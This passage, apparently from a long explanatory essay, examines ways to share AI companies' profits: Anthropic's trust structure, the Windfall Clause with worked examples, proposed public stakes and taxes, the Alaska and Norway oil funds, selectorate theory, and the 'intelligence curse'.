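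The company's defence is its structure. Its trustees have no financial stake, and they elect most of the board. Its founders have the votes to resist investors who want quicker returns, and the prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press an example of how that could help. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors had a duty to sell, even if they doubted he would run it fairly. The directors of a public benefit corporation could take such doubts into account.

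Anthropic says it will not slow down alone for the reason it gave in February. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have careful developers among the leaders, where they can study the most advanced systems and influence how others build them. It has also backed its promises by committing 5% of its shares to public purposes just before going public, which few companies have done. Anthropic contrasts the Fund with the growing share awards that technology companies commonly give their executives.

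The critics and the company are partly talking about different risks. The structure protects Anthropic fairly well from outside shareholders, as its designers intended. It protects much less against the founders' own mistakes or pressure from rivals, which worry Kreps. The February decision is informative because no shareholder forced it. The founders had unusual freedom to put safety before profit, and the company still decided that it could not make that promise alone.

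Competition puts less pressure on the promises to share money. Shares in the Fund do not reduce the cash Anthropic can spend on computing, and the founders' donations come out of their own wealth, so a rival that makes no such promises gains little advantage. Anthropic would lose revenue, while its rivals kept theirs, if it gave poor customers cheap access or held back a profitable product. It has made no comparable commitment to do either.

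## Public claims on AI profits: windfall clauses, wealth funds and taxes

Anthropic's board can decline to add shares to its fund, however valuable the company becomes. Other proposals would make such gifts mandatory, either through a contract signed early or through a law, so that it would matter much less what a company's leaders want when the profits arrive.

### A promise made before the money exists

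The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report that OpenAI helped to fund. The report's suggested rates are illustrative, and each applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of that profit the company gives away |
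|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the 20% rate would start at an annual profit of about $1.2 trillion, which no company has ever made. A company that made $1 trillion would owe only $8.8 billion. The clause is therefore insurance against an extreme outcome, and an AI company could become the most profitable in history and still share little of its profit.

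### Why a selfish company might sign early

The promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the profits in the example by 2060 and then owing $488 billion every year. They discount payments at 10% a year by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, and value the promise at about $650 million in 2019. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.

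The cost of signing a windfall clause rises steeply as the windfall gets closer. A company with a 10% chance of reaching the same profits in ten years would give up about $207 billion by the usual method. So the best time to ask companies to sign is before anyone knows which one will earn the windfall.

The benefits of signing a windfall clause could begin at once. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would please customers, attract researchers who want to work for a responsible company, and make governments less likely to impose heavy taxes or seize the business. None of these reasons requires the company to care about the people who would receive the money. But a promise that will probably never cost the company anything may not impress customers or governments much.

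A large enough promise could also discourage a dangerous race. In the previous section's example of two racing companies, leading is worth 100 and following 60. If these are profits, and the companies care only about profit, each gains 20 by racing at a cost of 5, whatever its rival does, so both race. If each had promised to give away 35 of the 100 it would earn by leading, certain leadership would be worth only 2.5 more than an even chance of it, which is less than the cost of racing, so neither would race. Promising 10, roughly what the illustrative rates take in the 2060 example, would not stop them.

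### Could anyone enforce it?

American courts usually enforce a promise to a charity even when the charity gives nothing in return. The small payments in the 1% bracket would also make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them.

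The same reasoning could undermine the clause. Greenman, commenting on a legal analysis of it, asked whether a court might base damages for a deliberate breach on what the promise was worth at signing. In the example, a company that owed $488 billion a year might then pay only about $1 billion, once. To prevent this, the charity would need a contract that entitled it to the promised money itself or fixed the damages in advance.

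For windfall clauses under English law, *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises drafters to state the clause's purpose and include explicit duties of good faith, so that a company cannot keep to the wording while defeating the aim. It also advises companies not to promote the clause loudly or urge others to sign, because that might break competition law. A company that followed this advice would lose some of the good publicity that was its reason for signing.

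A company could try to avoid payment by moving profits to a subsidiary, but the contract can cover the whole corporate group. Selling the valuable AI to a company that has not signed would help little, because the sale price would count as profit. Outright refusal to pay is harder to prevent, because any company that owed a large sum would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that such a company might outspend its opponents in court or bribe officials.

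No major AI company had signed a windfall clause by the start of 2025, according to the Metaculus forecasting question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020). None appears to have signed one since. The closest arrangement was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which it removed in 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that companies would become less willing to make such promises as large profits became more likely.

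### Shares for the American public

A government could instead take shares in AI companies and put them in a public wealth fund, a pool of assets whose returns go to citizens. OpenAI has suggested a small version of this. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company discussed donating 1% to 5% of its equity and had talked to White House officials for more than a year. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that the talks were still at an early stage in July. No agreement appears to have followed.

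At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $25 billion, or about $73 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each person would get less than $4 a year. OpenAI would have to be worth $10 trillion for the annual payment to reach $73.

The Trump administration was already interested in public ownership. In February 2025 the president ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, and that August the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, most of which it had previously promised.

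In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026)). It would apply to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million and give the government equal representation on their boards, according to 凤凰网's *美参议员桑德斯* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, adds that an independent commission would run the bill's fund and could block decisions that harm the public.

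Supporters estimate that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would give everyone in the United States about $1,000, and some of the money could also go to housing and other public needs (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

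A tax on shares that already exist cannot discourage the investment that created them. But investors who lose half their shares once may expect it to happen again. A vaccine maker may similarly expect a large buyer to push down the price once the factory is built. Suppose a new data centre costs 10 and should bring its investors 15. They will still build it if they see a one-in-five chance of another 50% tax, because they expect 13.5, but not if they are certain of the tax and expect only 7.5.

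Public ownership also gives the government a reason to protect the companies it is supposed to control. In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict of interest over OpenAI's offer. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) argues that the Sanders plan would give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail.

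The conflict extends to prices. Suppose Americans own half of the firm in the earlier pricing example and make up a quarter of its buyers. A government that counts only Americans' gains wants the firm to put a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 on buyers, which means a price of 46.7. If Americans owned only a quarter of the firm, the same government would want a price of 20. The larger stake makes the government more willing to overcharge its own citizens, because most of the extra money comes from foreigners.

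### Taxing profits instead

The American government already has a claim on AI profits through its 21% corporate tax. If a company pays out everything it earns after tax, a 5% stake would bring the public another $3.95 from every $100 of profit. Raising the tax rate to about 25% would bring in the same amount. A 50% stake would be equivalent to a tax rate of 60.5%.

Shares have some advantages over a tax. They gain value even while a company reinvests all its profits, and the company cannot reduce what it owes by reporting its profits abroad. But a tax also covers companies founded later, and it does not require officials to decide which firms count as AI companies or to sit on their boards.

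*Democratising AI* (2023) mentions a concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits. Norway's experience with oil is more encouraging. The government taxes oil companies' profits at 78% but bears roughly the same share of their costs, through deductions and refunds. A company that spends 10 on a project that brings in 12 effectively pays 2.2 and keeps 2.64. Its return is still 20%, so the tax gives it little reason to abandon the project. A similar tax on AI companies could take most of an unusually large profit without making ordinary investments unattractive. The government would also have to share the companies' losses, which have been large.

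### What happened to two oil funds

Alaska and Norway have used public funds to share the profits from oil. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the state's main pipeline, Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Under the state constitution, politicians may spend the fund's earnings but not its capital. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to pay part of the earnings directly to residents so they would have a reason to defend the fund.

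The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000 for each resident. For decades politicians hardly dared to cut it. When they asked voters in 1999 whether they could use some of the earnings to pay for government, more than 80% said no. The oil price collapsed in 2014, leaving a large deficit in a state with no income tax or general sales tax. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The dividend has since become part of the yearly budget argument. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025, which bought less than a third of what $1,000 had bought in 1982.

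The constitution protected Alaska's capital, but only voters protected the dividend, and they gave way when the alternatives were new taxes or worse services.

Norway set up its fund by law in 1990, six years before it made the first deposit. By the end of 2025 the fund held about $2 trillion, more than $350,000 for every Norwegian. Each year the government may spend roughly the fund's expected return, now set at 3%, or about $10,000 per person. The money goes through the ordinary budget rather than to citizens as cheques. The spending limit is a political guideline that parliament could abandon at any time. The populist Progress Party opposed the limit in 2001, but a finance minister from that party lowered it from 4% to 3% in 2017.

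The Canadian province of Alberta shows what can happen without such agreement or a regular dividend. It founded an oil fund in the same year as Alaska but stopped depositing oil revenue in 1987, and the fund was worth only about C$30 billion in 2025.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

All the public funds rely on a government sharing the money more widely than a company would. Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains when a government has a selfish reason to do this. Like Bentham, they assume that rulers want above all to stay in power, and they ask how many supporters a ruler needs for that.

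Suppose a country has a million citizens and its ruler has a budget of 1,000,000. The ruler can buy a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 5 to every citizen, or divide the money among supporters. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters can pay each of them 1,000, so they prefer the money. If the ruler needs 500,000, each gets only 2 and would rather have the water. Supporters prefer the water whenever the ruler needs more than 200,000 of them, because each payment is then less than 5.

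The water is worth 5,000,000 to the country, five times the private rewards, but the first ruler would lose power by providing it. The example does not assume that either ruler is kinder than the other.

The theory takes its name from the selectorate, everyone who could become one of the ruler's essential supporters. If 100,000 people could fill the 1,000 places, a supporter who helps a rival to power has perhaps a 1% chance of a place in the new group. Supporters therefore stay loyal for less than 1,000 each, and the ruler can keep the rest of the money. This helps explain how a dictator can grow rich while holding elections in which almost everyone votes.

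Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that governments with larger groups of essential supporters did better on many measures of public welfare. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of this evidence disappears after properly accounting for other features of democracy, such as civil liberties. It is also hard to measure how many supporters a ruler needs. Bueno de Mesquita's theory is still a useful guide to what a government will do with AI money. It suggests that a democracy would probably spread the money among its citizens, while a ruler who depends on a few generals would probably use it to buy their loyalty.

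### The intelligence curse

AI could weaken a government's reasons to look after its people, even in a democracy. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy run by AI to countries that depend on oil revenue. Where the state's income comes from oil rather than workers, rulers have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace junior office staff first and then their managers, until companies and governments no longer need most people's work.

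Suppose that spending 10 on schools raises wages, and therefore taxes on wages, by a fifth. If those taxes would otherwise bring in 80, the schools add 16, which is more than they cost. If AI has reduced wage taxes to 20, the schools add only 4, so a government that cared only about revenue would close them, however much the AI companies paid.

This argument depends partly on how badly oil affects governments, which political scientists dispute. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped autocrats stay in power, especially since the 1970s. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one.

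Wages might also recover. Drago and Laine themselves cite economic modelling by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse if AI can eventually do every task, but fall and then rise again if some tasks remain that only people can do.

Selectorate theory provides a stronger objection. A government that needs 500,000 votes has to please 500,000 people wherever its income comes from, so losing taxpayers does not by itself free it to neglect voters. But rulers also depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order to cancel an election. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler might need far fewer people. With 100,000 essential supporters instead of 500,000, the private reward per supporter in the example rises from 2 to 10, and the ruler no longer buys clean water.

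Drago and Laine therefore want stronger democratic institutions, and AI that individuals control and that makes them more productive. A public wealth fund is a less certain remedy. If its returns go to the treasury, the government comes to depend on AI income, as they fear. Dividends paid directly to citizens would give voters something to defend, though Alaska's legislators have still cut the state's dividends. In Alaska and Norway, politicians agreed to save oil revenue before much of it had arrived, when nobody depended on spending it.

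### People in other countries

The American proposals leave out about 96% of the world's people. The Sanders fund's $350 billion a year would be about $1,000 for each American, or $43 each if everyone on earth shared it. With logarithmic utility, $43 does about twice as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as $1,000 does for an American living on $50,000. But foreigners can't vote in American elections, so selectorate theory predicts that Congress will give the money to Americans rather than share it worldwide.

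The Windfall Clause's main advantage over a national tax is that it can reach these people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the body distributing the money could have elected members, take direction from international organisations, or let individuals sue over how it spends the funds. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, describes a related idea, a Windfall Trust in which everyone born on earth would own a share. The trust would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, according to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. Neither plan has any windfall to distribute. In October 2025, forecasts shown beside AABoyles's question put the chance of a global system for sharing AI's benefits before 2030 at 0.2%.

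International law has one small precedent in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. It requires most countries that extract oil more than 200 nautical miles from their coasts to eventually share up to 7% of the oil's value, with particular attention to poor countries. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has never joined the convention.

Governments elsewhere can tax AI companies' sales to their residents, much as Britain charges a 2% tax on the revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Their power to do this depends on how much they need American trade. Canada cancelled a similar tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Poor countries that wanted generic HIV medicines faced the same kind of pressure.

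A country with savings can also buy a share of AI profits. Norway's oil fund owns more than 1% of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, so Norwegians already receive some of these profits without asking an American company or government for them. Such a stake would help people most in the poorest countries, which are least able to buy one.
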